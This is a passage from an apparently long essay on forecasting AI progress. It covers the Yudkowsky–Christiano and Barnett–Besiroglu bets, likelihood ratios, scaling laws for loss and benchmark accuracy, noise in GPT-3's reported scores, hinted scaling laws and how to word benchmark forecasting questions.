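Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) ran into this problem in a written discussion of takeoff speed, or how quickly AI will go from roughly human abilities to far beyond them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had long warned that such an AI would probably kill everyone. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI, expected a more gradual transition. In an earlier essay, he had predicted that world economic output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within one year. Yudkowsky expected growth to stay ordinary until some laboratory's prototype crossed a threshold, after which the world would end almost at once.

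These are very different futures, and each man thought the other's outlook had predicted recent AI progress poorly. Christiano asked for bets about 2025, but they looked for hours and found hardly any.

Yudkowsky later said one reason was that his story looks like business as usual until the world ends sharply, and Christiano's looks like smooth growth until it ends smoothly, so both would forecast the next few years by extending straight lines. They also disagreed about how to measure progress. Christiano wanted to use revenue and investment, but Yudkowsky thought regulation would keep even very capable AI from earning much, so low revenue would not count against his view. He also doubted that anyone could measure the overall speed of AI progress.

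Codex, OpenAI's new programming model, seemed a promising subject for a bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky. Christiano guessed that its value would start somewhere below $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years, or if it leapt ahead within two years and programmers adopted it everywhere. He might have bet on "literally anything else but" the path Christiano specified. Christiano wanted a single threshold to bet over or under, but they never found one.

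They came a little closer to a testable disagreement on economic growth. Christiano thought it very likely that the world economy would grow by 10% in some year before any catastrophe, and Yudkowsky agreed that such growth would fit Christiano's view much better than his own. But a bet on this could resolve in Yudkowsky's favor only once the world had ended.

A forecast like Yudkowsky's, which spreads probability over many possible surprises, is testable, but it takes many cases. Christiano suggested collecting five surprising events that Yudkowsky considered 20% likely and he himself considered 5% likely. An event that happens would favour Yudkowsky more strongly than one that doesn't would favour Christiano. If the events are independent and none of them happens, the likelihood ratio favours Christiano by (0.95/0.80)^5, or about 2.4 to one. If exactly one happens, it favours Yudkowsky by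 about two to one.

Yudkowsky replied that Christiano could publish his expectations for the next five years without an opponent and get credit if he was right. Christiano answered that he knew how to compare two forecasters but mostly didn't know how to judge one on an absolute scale. This is close to the difference between the likelihood ratio and Meehl's index. Yudkowsky has a point, since a precise forecast is risky even if nobody opposes it. But success would earn Christiano credit for his forecasting in general, without showing that he was right about takeoff.

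Christiano did offer one such forecast, that the chipmaker Nvidia would lose its large markup and fall behind other companies exposed to AI. He was willing to use the chip manufacturer TSMC as the comparison, but he set no date. Nvidia's shares fell further than TSMC's in 2022 and then rose far more over the next two years, so the forecast could be judged right or badly wrong depending on the date chosen.

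### Who predicted GPT-3

Yudkowsky and Christiano each said GPT-3 fit their own model of AI progress. Yudkowsky thought it had surprised people who believed the economist Robin Hanson, who had argued for smooth, piecemeal progress. He added that the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 could be seen as many abilities appearing at once. Christiano said GPT-3 felt much closer to what he had expected than to what Yudkowsky had. Yudkowsky objected that "it kinda is important to say it in advance", and gave Dario Amodei, who had helped lead the work at OpenAI, some credit for doing so. Christiano had just made the same complaint about Yudkowsky. Neither had given GPT-3's results a probability beforehand, so we can't calculate a likelihood ratio between their views.

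Christiano and Yudkowsky may also have been thinking of different results. The smooth fall in loss fits Christiano's outlook, and the sudden arrival of abilities such as arithmetic fits Yudkowsky's. In a follow-up discussion with Ajeya Cotra, who studied AI timelines (how soon various levels of AI will arrive), Yudkowsky asked how to measure the progress from GPT-2 to GPT-3 in a way that captured the qualitative change many people felt. Christiano proposed talking about a particular application, and remarked that spending 100 times more was a lot more money.

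Go provided better numbers, but they did little to settle the disagreement either. Christiano estimated that AlphaZero, DeepMind's Go program, was at least five years ahead of the earlier trend. After working through the ratings again, he raised this to about ten years and agreed that ten was "just a lot bigger than 5". He did not change his mind about takeoff, and he may have been right not to, given how little anyone had invested in Go before DeepMind. But neither side had said beforehand how many years ahead of trend would count as a jump, so doubling the estimate did not commit Christiano to changing his view.

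He did suggest a reasonable rule for such cases. He could accept that their central disagreement had no consequences anyone could observe in advance, but then neither should claim that his own worldview had been making great predictions.

### The Olympiad bet

Yudkowsky and Christiano did find one real disagreement, over whether an AI would soon win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students with six problems set over two days. Yudkowsky suspected that automated theorem-proving might advance suddenly and win gold. Christiano at first gave this a probability of about 1% for 2024 and less than 4% by the end of 2025. When someone mentioned that the forecasting site Metaculus estimated about 8% by 2025, Yudkowsky said his own probability was at least 16%. Christiano then looked through ten past exams and found that in some years four solved problems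 had been enough for gold. He could imagine a very impressive prover passing two of the ten exams, and perhaps four others with some difficulty, and he raised his estimate to 8%.

Christiano published the final terms of his bet with Yudkowsky in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022). An AI built before the exam had to reach the gold medal standard, within the contest's time limits, in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano gave this less than 8% and Yudkowsky more than 16%, which Christiano later took to mean exactly 16%. Christiano also gave 4% to an AI solving the hardest problem. Problem 6 would count as the hardest unless it was geometry, or it was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics. In those cases, problem 3 would count instead.

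Yudkowsky and Christiano were betting for credibility, which Christiano measured in bits, where one bit is a likelihood ratio of two to one. A gold medal would favour Yudkowsky by 16/8, or one bit. No gold medal would favour Christiano by 92/84, or about an eighth of a bit. Christiano would therefore need to win about eight such bets to make up for losing one.

Shortly before the 2025 exam, Christiano added more detailed rules on the page of a prediction market, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The AI could write its proofs in ordinary or formal language, but would get no partial credit. It had 4.5 hours for each day's problems. Its developers had to fix the system before they saw the exam, and they could not make a hundred full attempts and report the best. Christiano also noticed that Yudkowsky's wording in the original exchange was ambiguous. A capability that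 existed "by end of 2025" might include an AI finished in the autumn and tested on that July's problems. Christiano said he would have given that version about a 10% chance.

The ambiguity did not affect the outcome. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an AI had solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold, and Christiano confirmed that the market should resolve to yes. Neither AI solved problem 6, so the event he had given a 4% chance did not happen. His rule for choosing the hardest problem had already proved useful in 2024, when DeepMind's systems solved problem 6, which was algebra, but not problem 3, which counted as the hardest because it was combinatorics.

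Yudkowsky won the bet because his forecast was less wrong than Christiano's, but he had still thought it 84% likely that no AI would get gold. A commenter who had posted an estimate of 30% beat them both, having given an AI gold almost twice the probability Yudkowsky did and almost four times the probability Christiano did.

Christiano had also written that a gold medal would raise his probability of a hard (very fast) takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%, and his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to around 40%. The first change implies a likelihood ratio of about 2.3. Combined with his overall 8% probability of a gold medal, this means he gave gold about a 13% chance if a hard takeoff was coming and about 6% if not.

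He also specified what a gold medal would not show. The bet mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in. The result would be weak evidence about how well extrapolating trends works, because theorem-proving had almost no trend to extrapolate. It would also be weak evidence about whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, because few people had invested in this one. Since he published this more than three years before the result, neither he nor Yudkowsky could easily exaggerate its importance afterwards.

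Luck also played a part. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. By these ratings, five of the 2025 problems were easy or medium, which had happened in only one other year since 2000. The remaining problem was one of the three hardest in that period. AIs across a wide range of ability would therefore have solved exactly five, and Epoch AI regards the result as incremental progress, mainly in reliability. This is a good reason not to infer too much about what the AIs could do, but it doesn't excuse Christiano's 8% forecast, because he knew that some exams were easier than others and had raised his forecast for that reason.

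### Seven conditions for short timelines

In April 2022, a LessWrong post claimed there was a more than 30% chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. Barnett and Besiroglu responded in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* (2022) by listing seven achievements and offering to bet that no more than one would happen. They offered even odds for the period up to January 1, 2026, but for the period up to January 1, 2030, the other side had to stake three dollars for each dollar of theirs.

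Two people accepted the bet. Tomás B. staked $500 against $500 on the 2026 version, and Nathan Helm-Burger staked $1,500 against $500 on the 2030 version. Matthew Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Tamay Besiroglu that December, so nobody formally ruled on the separate conditions. The table gives each condition's status at the 2026 deadline and Barnett's later criticisms of the conditions.

| Condition | Status at the start of 2026 | Barnett's later view |
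|---|---|---|
| Over 80% on every task in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects | Average above 80% since 2023; no ruling on every task | Guessing alone scores 25% |
| A training run of over 10^30 FLOP, or on hardware that would cost $1 billion to rent | Far short of 10^30 FLOP; no ruling on the cost | The existing trend would get there within about 3.5 years |
| Over 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator | Met in 2024 | About 80% of the problems are routine |
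| Over 80% on the hardest APPS programming problems, at the first attempt | No ruling | Incorrect programs can pass the tests |
| Olympiad gold, on Christiano's terms | Met in July 2025 | Christiano may have exaggerated the difficulty |
| A robot that reliably does the dishes at nearly human speed | No qualifying demonstration | Still a good condition |
| Fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles by a self-driving Tesla | No qualifying figures | Most drivers cover more than that in a lifetime |

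The MATH and Olympiad results were enough to decide the bet, but both came after the concessions. *AI forecasting two years in* gives the best MATH score at the end of June 2023 as 69.6%, so Barnett paid while the record was still well short of the 90% he had specified. He expected to lose and preferred to settle early.

He criticized himself over the conditions. He had relied on other people's descriptions of MATH as a difficult set of competition problems, and when he finally downloaded it, he found that an ordinary calculator program could solve many of the problems. The previous best score, 6.9%, had come from a version of GPT-2, already an old and small model. He thought anyone familiar with the benchmarks could have seen that he and Besiroglu were making poor predictions.

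The odds were also a problem. The 2030 version broke even at a 75% chance of at least two achievements, so Helm-Burger would profit on average if the chance was higher and Barnett if it was lower. Barnett could therefore take the bet even though he put his chance of losing above 50%. Someone who gave a 30% chance to dangerous AI and a 60% chance to at least two of the achievements would have agreed with the original post and still preferred Barnett's side of the bet.

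When commenters pointed this out, Barnett answered that the achievements fell well short of AGI, so anyone who gave AGI a 30% chance should give them a much higher one. That is reasonable, but a chance can be much higher than 30% without exceeding 75%. Some of the achievements may also not be necessary for an AI to be dangerous. One commenter argued that an AI could take over the world without being able to wash dishes.

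The lack of takers wasn't good evidence against short timelines either. Someone who expects a catastrophe by 2030 has little use for money that arrives in 2030, and Helm-Burger was risking $1,500 for almost eight years to win $500. The person who doubts the catastrophe can instead pay at once, and the other repays a larger sum if the date passes without one. Yudkowsky had made such a bet with the economist Bryan Caplan.

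### What the lost bet showed

The outcome showed that Barnett and Besiroglu had underestimated how soon AI would beat these benchmarks, partly because they had overestimated how hard the benchmarks were. One commenter thought Barnett should now accept the claim he had bet against, that AI would be extremely dangerous within three to seven years. Barnett refused because he saw a huge gap between doing well on benchmarks and transforming the economy.

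He did shorten his timelines. If AGI means an AI that scores very highly on college exams, his median date moved from about 2030 to 2025 within two years. If it means an AI that radically transforms the human condition, his median moved from about 2070 to 2047, though he considered the mid-2030s the most likely time. He put the median so late because regulation, war or other setbacks might cause long delays.

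A likelihood ratio helps show how far the bet should have moved him. Suppose someone with short timelines gave a 90% chance to at least two of the achievements by 2026, and someone with long timelines gave 45%. Two or more achievements would then favour short timelines by two to one, while fewer than two would favour long timelines by 5.5 to one (55/10). With these illustrative numbers, the bet was a much better test of short timelines than of long ones. The outcome somewhat supports short timelines, but a person who started out confident in long ones could reasonably keep most of that confidence.

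After Google's Minerva model did unexpectedly well on MATH in 2022, Barnett said he had learned mainly that the dataset was easy, not that language models were surprisingly good at mathematics. One can say this about any benchmark after a model has solved it, so the explanation could become an excuse if he used it too often. A commenter offered to bet again at the same odds, replacing MATH with something closer to what Barnett had thought MATH measured. Barnett declined, admitting that he had been too careless the first time and did not want to spend the effort on finding a replacement. His distinction between easy benchmarks and real ability therefore remained untested.

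### Proxies and worldviews

One could object that all these bets settle only a proxy and don't test the worldview behind it, and Christiano partly agreed. He said the Olympiad bet compared a few hours of his thinking with a few hours of Yudkowsky's, but people really wanted to know whose underlying model was right. A commenter proposed updating in Yudkowsky's favour by a factor of only 1.05, instead of two, if Yudkowsky won. Christiano accepted that neither of them had thought carefully enough to justify insisting on the larger figure.

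Evidence about a worldview nearly always comes through proxies, but the two sides can agree in advance on how much a given proxy is worth. To do that, they need to state how likely the result would be if each worldview were true, which may differ from how likely they think it is. Christiano's planned change of mind about hard takeoff, with its figures of 13% and 6%, does this implicitly. If the two probabilities are nearly equal, the bet is a poor test of the worldview, though it may still be a good test of someone's knowledge of mathematics contests. Someone who cannot name any proxy on which the probabilities differ should stop citing recent events as support.

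Several bets together can provide stronger evidence than one. Ten independent results, each favouring the same side by two to one, would together favour it by about a thousand to one. But the conditions on Barnett and Besiroglu's list were mostly not independent. A general improvement in language models would raise scores on MMLU, MATH and APPS together, so meeting all three conditions would be much weaker evidence than three independent successes.

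Benchmarks may be the wrong proxies for this disagreement. A later survey found that people with short and long timelines forecast benchmark results about equally well, as one would expect if they disagree mainly about what happens after AI systems master the benchmarks. Economic growth and robots that do household chores are closer to what they disagree about, but predictions about them take longer to resolve. Christiano and Yudkowsky had the same difficulty in 2021. The growth bet fitted their dispute better than the Olympiad bet did, but it could not pay Yudkowsky until it was too late to matter.

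## Why loss is easier to predict than benchmark scores

Loss is much easier to forecast than benchmark scores, because several steps separate a model's probabilities from its right and wrong answers, and because many tests have too few questions to measure small changes. Even so, Yudkowsky and Christiano bet on an exam result, Barnett and Besiroglu bet mostly on benchmark scores, and neither pair bet on loss.

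### A power law with a floor

Researchers usually write the scaling law for loss as

L(C) = E + A·C^(−α)

where C is training compute and E, A and α are constants that they estimate from small training runs. E is the floor, the error that would remain even with unlimited compute. It is above zero because a writer could often have continued a sentence in several ways, and no model can know which one the writer chose. The other term, A·C^(−α), is the error that more compute can remove.

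Suppose small runs give E = 1.7, A = 1.5 and α = 0.15, with C in units of 10^18 FLOP. A run of 10^18 FLOP then has a loss of 1.7 + 1.5 = 3.2. Since 100^(−0.15) is about 0.5, every hundredfold increase in compute halves the removable error. The loss is therefore about 2.45 at 10^20 FLOP, and the forecast for 10^22 FLOP is about 2.08.

The formula Gwern used for GPT-3 has no floor. Such a formula can fit well over a few orders of magnitude but becomes inaccurate beyond that. A power law without a floor that passes through the same two small runs gives a loss of 1.88 at 10^22 FLOP. At 10^24 FLOP it gives 1.44, which is impossible if the floor is 1.7, while the law with a floor gives 1.89.

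Loss changes smoothly partly because it is an average over a great many pieces of text, so luck hardly affects it. A benchmark score averages over fewer items, so luck affects it more. Loss also depends only on the probability the model gave to the text that actually came next. Any increase in that probability lowers the loss a little, but it may leave a benchmark score unchanged.

### From loss to accuracy

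Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced what happens to this regularity on multiple-choice tests. The tester usually reads off the probability that the model gives to each option as a continuation of the question, and turns these probabilities into a score in four steps:

1. Take the logarithm of the probability of the correct option. This is essentially the loss on one question.
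2. Convert the logarithm back into a probability.
3. Divide by the total probability of all the options on offer, ignoring everything else the model might have written.
4. Mark the answer right if the correct option has the largest share, and wrong otherwise.

Schaeffer and his colleagues did this for five families of models, with up to 13 billion parameters, on twelve benchmarks. For each question, they measured the correlation between the result of each step and training compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of hard school science questions, about 90% had a correlation above 0.75 at step 1. Step 2 does not change how the models rank. After step 3, only about 40% were still above 0.75, and step 4 lowered the correlations further.

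Step 3 makes benchmark scores harder to predict because it brings in the probabilities of the wrong options. Suppose a small model gives the correct option a probability of 0.02 and each of three wrong options 0.01. It gets the question right because the correct option has the highest probability. A larger model gives the correct option 0.10, five times as much, but gives one of the wrong options 0.15. The larger model gets the question wrong even though its loss on the question is much lower.

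Larger models tended to put more probability on both the right and wrong options, presumably because they are better at recognizing plausible answers. But among questions with the same probability on the correct option, the probability on the wrong ones varied by many orders of magnitude. To forecast accuracy from probabilities, one would have to forecast the strongest wrong option on each question, and it is unclear whether anyone can. Replacing accuracy with the Brier score, which gives partial credit according to the probabilities, did not restore the lost correlation.

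Schaeffer and colleagues argue that these ups and downs need not cancel out over a whole test, since moving probability from one wrong option to another changes the answer only if one of them was competing with the correct option. But they measured correlations on single questions, and the total score on a test can be steadier than the results on each question. Samir Gadre and colleagues had found clearer trends by averaging over dozens of benchmarks, although single tasks remained hard to predict. The four steps explain why accuracy is harder to forecast than loss, but we can't use them to work out how large the errors will be.

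Tests that require a written answer can produce sudden jumps in a different way. If an answer consists of three pieces of text and the model gets each one right with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability p³. As p rises from 0.3 to 0.6 to 0.9, the score rises from 3% to 22% to 73%. GPT-3's arithmetic tests accepted only the exact answer, so steady improvement on individual digits may have contributed to the jump in its scores.

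### Floor effects

When a test is much too hard for the small models, their scores stay near zero, or near chance if they can guess, and give a forecaster no trend to extrapolate. This floor effect is unrelated to the floor E in the law for loss.

The usual curve for accuracy is an S-shaped sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. The curve is flat near 0% and 100% and steepest at 50%. Two scores are enough to determine the line for z, but if both come from the flat part at the bottom, small errors in them can change the line a lot.

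For example, suppose a model scores 0.5% after 10^20 FLOP of training and another scores 1% after 10^21. A sigmoid through these points gives 4% at 10^23 FLOP. If the second model had scored 2%, the forecast would have been 25%. On a test with 256 questions, the difference between 1% and 2% is two or three questions.

### Which of GPT-3's jumps were real

Luck also affects scores well above the floor. If a model has a probability p of answering a typical question correctly, its score on n questions has a standard error of

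√(p(1−p)/n)

This makes it possible to test the jumps that dxu and nostalgebraist argued about. Brown and colleagues used 2,000 problems for each arithmetic test, and BoolQ has about 3,270 questions. The other tests are much smaller. All eight CB scores match a whole number of right answers out of 56 (for instance, 42.9% is 24 and 82.1% is 46). The RTE scores likewise fit a set of 277 questions, and the WSC scores fit a set of 104.

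At 75% accuracy, the standard error is about 6 points on CB and less than 1 point on BoolQ. The standard error of a gain is the square root of the sum of the two scores' squared standard errors. The table shows it for the step from 13 billion to 175 billion parameters. WSC gained nothing over that step, so its row covers the full range that dxu called regular improvement, from 2.7 billion parameters upward.

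| Task | Questions | Gain in points | Standard error of the gain | Gain divided by error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | about 3,270 | 7.3 | 1.1 | 6.7 |
| CB | 56 | 16 | 8.1 | 2.0 |
| RTE | 277 | 12.3 | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| WSC | 104 | 12.5 | 6.4 | 2.0 |
| Two-digit addition | 2,000 | 44.5 | 1.1 | 40 |

Luck alone produces a ratio of 2 or more, in either direction, about one time in twenty. A ratio that large would be fair evidence for a single comparison chosen in advance, but dxu picked the most striking jumps from dozens of curves with seven steps each. The gains on addition and BoolQ are certainly too large to be luck, and the gain on RTE probably is too. The gains on CB and WSC could easily be luck.

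CB is the weakest case. Its final jump was nine more correct answers, from 37 to 46. The score had risen by nine answers twice before, when the model grew from 125 million to 350 million parameters and from 760 million to 1.3 billion, and it fell back both times. GPT-3 also scored only 75.6% on CB's separate test set, compared with 82.1% on the 56 questions.

The calculation treats the two scores as independent, but the models answered the same questions, so the true errors are probably somewhat smaller. It would help to know which CB answers changed. Chance could easily explain the improvement if GPT-3 gained 17 correct answers and lost eight, but is a less likely explanation if it gained nine and lost none.

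dxu also cited the third round of ANLI, another test of whether one statement follows from another. Brown's team estimated a standard error of 1.2 points for its 1,500 questions. The smaller models all scored about 33%, which is chance, while GPT-3 closed almost half the gap between chance and the best existing system. That jump is probably real as well.

nostalgebraist was right that CB and WSC were too noisy to read, but wrong about BoolQ. Even the BoolQ plateau is too flat to be luck. At about 2 points per doubling, the score should have risen by 4.5 points between 2.7 billion and 13 billion parameters. It fell by 0.1, a shortfall of about four standard errors.

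### What the prompt adds

The standard error accounts for chance in which questions are on the test, but not for the effect of the prompt, which can be larger. With 32 examples in the prompt, GPT-3 reliably outscored the 13-billion-parameter model on BoolQ, by 7.3 points. Without examples, it scored 5.7 points lower than the smaller model, and that difference is also reliable because its standard error is only about 1.2 points.

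For most SuperGLUE tasks, the team drew new examples for each question, so the effect of any particular set averages out. For WSC, they used the same examples for every question, so an unlucky choice could have shifted the whole score, and adding more questions would not have helped. Drawing new examples also doesn't average out the effect of the prompt's wording, and better wording later raised the WiC score by more than 20 points.

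Each point on the GPT-3 curves also comes from a single training run. Two runs of the same size can end with different scores because of their random starting points, and one run isn't enough to estimate that variation. For these reasons, a forecast that has to be accurate to within a few points should specify the prompt as well as the test.

### The dispute over scaling laws for benchmarks

Researchers still dispute whether scores on benchmark tasks, called "downstream" because they come after the training on text, follow scaling laws. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) checked whether plotting accuracy against a simple transformation of the loss gave a straight line on the 46 tasks that Gadre and colleagues had studied. It did on 18 tasks, or 39%. On the other 28, scores worsened with scale, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, were very noisy or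 showed no trend.

Lourie and colleagues also found that the trends depended on how researchers set up the experiment. On CoQA, a test of questions asked in conversation, models trained on the RedPajama corpus seemed to improve sooner than models trained on the C4 corpus. The order reversed when the team measured loss on computer code instead of on C4. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in one group's experiments but followed a clear scaling law in another's. BoolQ scores appeared to have no trend in the second group's data, but Lourie and colleagues attribute that to the models' losses being too similar to show one.

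The BoolQ case suggests that some irregular curves result from thin data. The 39% is also based on the shapes of curves rather than the size of forecasting errors. A forecaster might predict a task's score to within 3 points even if its curve is too noisy to count as lawful.

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, did measure forecasting errors. Earlier methods had two stages, in which researchers predicted loss (or something like it) from compute and then accuracy from loss. Krajewski's team at Apple argued that the errors of the two stages compound, and predicted accuracy directly from compute:

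−log Q = A/C^α

Q is accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that chance counts as zero. If α is 0.3, every tenfold increase in compute halves −log Q, which replaces Q with its square root. A starting Q of 4% then rises to 20%, 45%, 67% and 82% over four tenfold increases. The curve is S-shaped and has only two constants to estimate.

The team trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on twelve benchmarks. They estimated the constants from runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and predicted the scores of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The error averaged 2.0 points and ranged from 0.5 on SciQ, a set of science questions, to 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems.

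These are good results under favourable conditions. The models all used the same recipe and the same ratio of text to parameters, and the researchers left out any run that scored less than 5 points above chance. A factor of 6.7 is also only about half the size of the last step to GPT-3, which multiplied compute by about 13.

GPT-3's two-digit addition scores show how the direct law can fail. Only two of the models with up to 6.7 billion parameters scored above 5%, at 8.9% and 11.9%. Fitting the law to those two scores gives about 14% for the 13-billion-parameter model and 26% for GPT-3, but they scored 55.5% and 100%. The test is rough because the GPT-3 family did not keep the ratio of training text to parameters fixed, but errors of 42 and 74 points are too large for that to explain.

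The two teams disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Krajewski's team held the recipe constant, while Lourie's looked at what happens when it varies. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) calls the record of downstream laws mixed, but cites a finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that helps to reconcile the two teams' results. As long as the training data stay the same, loss corresponds to capability, even across models that differ in size, architecture and tokenizer. A forecaster who knows the next model will have new training data should therefore trust the old curve less.

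### Forecasting the rest of a run, or the best of many models

Lourie, Hu and Cho later worked with two other researchers to train a small neural network to forecast benchmark scores, instead of choosing a formula (Hu, Pan et al., 2026, *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*). The network takes the scores from the first 20% of a training run and the probabilities the language model gives to 256,000 pieces of text, and predicts the scores for the remaining 80%. Over 66 tasks, its average error was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for a logistic law (a sigmoid that converts average loss into accuracy).

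The researchers gave the logistic law the true loss at every later point, so its 3.56-point error came entirely from predicting accuracy from loss. But the network also used early scores from the run it was forecasting, which the logistic law did not. A version given those scores but no text probabilities still beat the logistic law on nine of the ten main benchmarks. Much of the improvement therefore probably comes from the early scores, which don't exist for a model that is not yet in training.

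The network also gives ranges, and those meant to contain 80% of the scores contained 77.6%. BoolQ was again the hardest of the main benchmarks to predict, with an average error of 5.3 points.

Forecasters can also predict the best score that developers are likely to reach with a given amount of compute, instead of one model's score. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, using several thousand models, most of them open-weight models that other people had trained further. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted a sigmoid that 98% of the models should fall below. They fitted it to models from one period, usually three months long, and checked it on models from the next.

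On four benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, the share of new models below the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. On the hardest problems from MATH, the curve kept rising as developers got more out of the same compute. The estimated attainable accuracy on those problems with 10^24 FLOP is 54%, but this applies only to the models in the sample and to one fixed way of testing them.

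The stability is less impressive than it sounds. If only 96% of models fall below a curve meant for 98%, then 4% exceed it, twice the intended share. Averaged over all six benchmarks, the sigmoid's error was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute. Zhang and colleagues checked their curves only at levels of compute that earlier models had already reached, so the results don't show that the boundary extends to larger models.

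### Hints for models that score zero

The methods described so far need models that score above the floor. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, November 2026) presents a method that can use models still at the floor. The method makes the test gradually easier until even the small models get some questions right, then works back to the original test.

The hint level, H, is the amount of help the model gets, and H = 0 is the original test. One method shows the model the first part of a worked solution, and another shows the whole solution with some of the words hidden. In both, H is the fraction of the solution shown. In a third method, called logit mixing, a stronger "teacher" model with access to the solution helps choose each word, and H sets the teacher's weight.

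Most of the evidence comes from Delphi, a series of openly released models whose developers registered a forecast of the largest one's loss before training it. Van Adrichem's team tested models at twelve levels of compute, from 3 × 10^18 to 10^23 FLOP, on 256 GSM8K problems. Without hints, every model below 10^22 FLOP scored between 0.5% and 2%. With half the words of the solution visible, every model from 9 × 10^18 FLOP upward scored above 7%.

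Accuracy rose smoothly with the hint level, and more help had much the same effect as more compute. The team therefore described both with one formula, the joint law:

accuracy = max(F, B + (T − B)·σ(β₁c + β₂H + β₃))

Here c is the base-10 logarithm of compute, F is the flat score of models that have not yet begun to improve, and B and T are the bottom and top of the S-curve. The ratio β₂/β₁ is the increase in c that would have the same effect as raising help, H, by one unit. If β₁ were 1.5 and β₂ were 3, raising H by 0.5 would help a model as much as ten times the compute.

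To make a forecast, the researchers estimate the six constants from the small models' scores at every hint level, then set H to zero and c to the large model's value. Using logit mixing and models of at most 10^20 FLOP, which could barely do the task, they predicted the 10^23 FLOP model's score of 25.9% to within 3 points, despite the thousandfold difference in compute.

An ordinary sigmoid fitted only to the unhinted scores of the same models predicted scores 13 points too low. Including models of up to 10^22 FLOP reduced the error only to 12 points. In one of the paper's graphs, the ordinary sigmoid instead predicts scores that are too high, because that graph uses only the three smallest models. When all the scores are near zero, small irregularities determine whether the curve rises too early or too late. The most extreme example involved the Qwen2.5 family on problems from AIME, an American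 mathematics competition. From the two smallest models, the ordinary sigmoid predicted nearly 100% for a model that scored 12%, while the average of the two solution-based hint methods was off by 3 points.

Hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3 across Delphi and several families of released models on GSM8K, AIME and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions.

Van Adrichem and colleagues also tried forecasting Delphi's accuracy in two stages, first predicting a form of loss from compute, using a power law with a floor, and then predicting accuracy from that loss. When they used only the small models, the forecast stayed near zero and missed by 16 to 24 points, because the second stage still involved fitting a sigmoid to scores near zero. Adding stronger models from outside the series fixed the sigmoid, but the largest Delphi model was on a steep part of it, where a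 small error in predicted loss becomes a large error in accuracy.

A hint that makes a test easier is useful only if it also separates models that look the same on the original test. As a check, the team considered giving the model the right answer with probability H. At H = 0.5, every model that scores zero on its own would score 50%, so the hinted scores would not show which of them is closer to solving the problems. The team proved that hints of this kind can never improve a forecast.

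The method has so far worked best on a single series of models, and all the forecasts were retrospective, since the large models already existed. The researchers had trained most of the smaller Delphi models three times from different random starting points. With only one run for most model sizes, the average error of the logit-mixing forecasts rose from 3.3 points to 10.2. The method also requires correct worked solutions, which will be scarce for tests that no model can yet pass, and those are the tests people most want to forecast.

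### What a forecaster can state sharply

The table lists what forecasters can predict to within a few points and how far anyone has tested those predictions. Forecasters can predict loss more accurately than that.

| Quantity | Needed beforehand | Tested range | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | Smaller runs with similar data and methods | About 100 times the compute, for GPT-3 | Small deviations from the power law |
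| Accuracy on a given test | Smaller models clearly above chance, with the same recipe | Up to 6.7 times the compute | 2 points on average, 5.6 on GSM8K |
| Accuracy later in a training run | The first 20% of the run | The remaining 80% | 2 points on average, 5.3 on BoolQ |
| Accuracy when small models score near zero | Worked solutions and repeated training runs | 1,000 times the compute, for Delphi | Within 3 points |
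| Upper boundary of scores for a given compute | Many models with similar compute | The next three months or so | Share of models below it within 2 points on four of six tests |

If forecast errors average 2 points and follow a bell curve, a range that contains the score 90% of the time has to extend about 4 points in each direction, not 2. It should be wider still if the next model has new training data or if its developers change the prompt.

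Even a crude method would have produced checkable forecasts in 2020. For each task, someone at OpenAI could have drawn a straight line through the scores of the 350-million-parameter and 13-billion-parameter models and extended it to GPT-3.

| Task | Straight-line forecast | GPT-3's score |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 77.1 | 77.5 |
| CB | 71.3 | 82.1 |
| RTE | 69.4 | 72.9 |
| WSC | 85.4 | 75.0 |
| Two-digit addition | 92.5 | 100 |

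The average error is 6.5 points, and the two largest misses are on CB and WSC, which have the fewest questions. It is easy to choose a good line after seeing the answer, and the addition forecast depends on including the 13-billion-parameter model, since a line ending at 6.7 billion would have given about 21%. Still, each of the five forecasts is a specific number that GPT-3's scores could have shown to be wrong.

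## Wording a benchmark question so that it can be settled

The question "Will an AI score at least 90% on FrontierMath Tier 4 by the end of 2026?" specifies a test, a score and a date. (FrontierMath is a collection of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems, and Tier 4 is its research-level part.) But two people could agree on everything that happened in 2026 and still answer differently, because the question doesn't specify which AIs count or what happens if some of the problems turn out to be faulty.

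Forecasters write resolution criteria, the rules for settling a question. For a benchmark, these should specify the systems, the version and subset of the test, the metric, the elicitation method, the deadline, and the source of the score. They should also cover what to do if the benchmark changes or disappears. Gaps in each of these areas have caused problems.

### Which systems, problems and scores count

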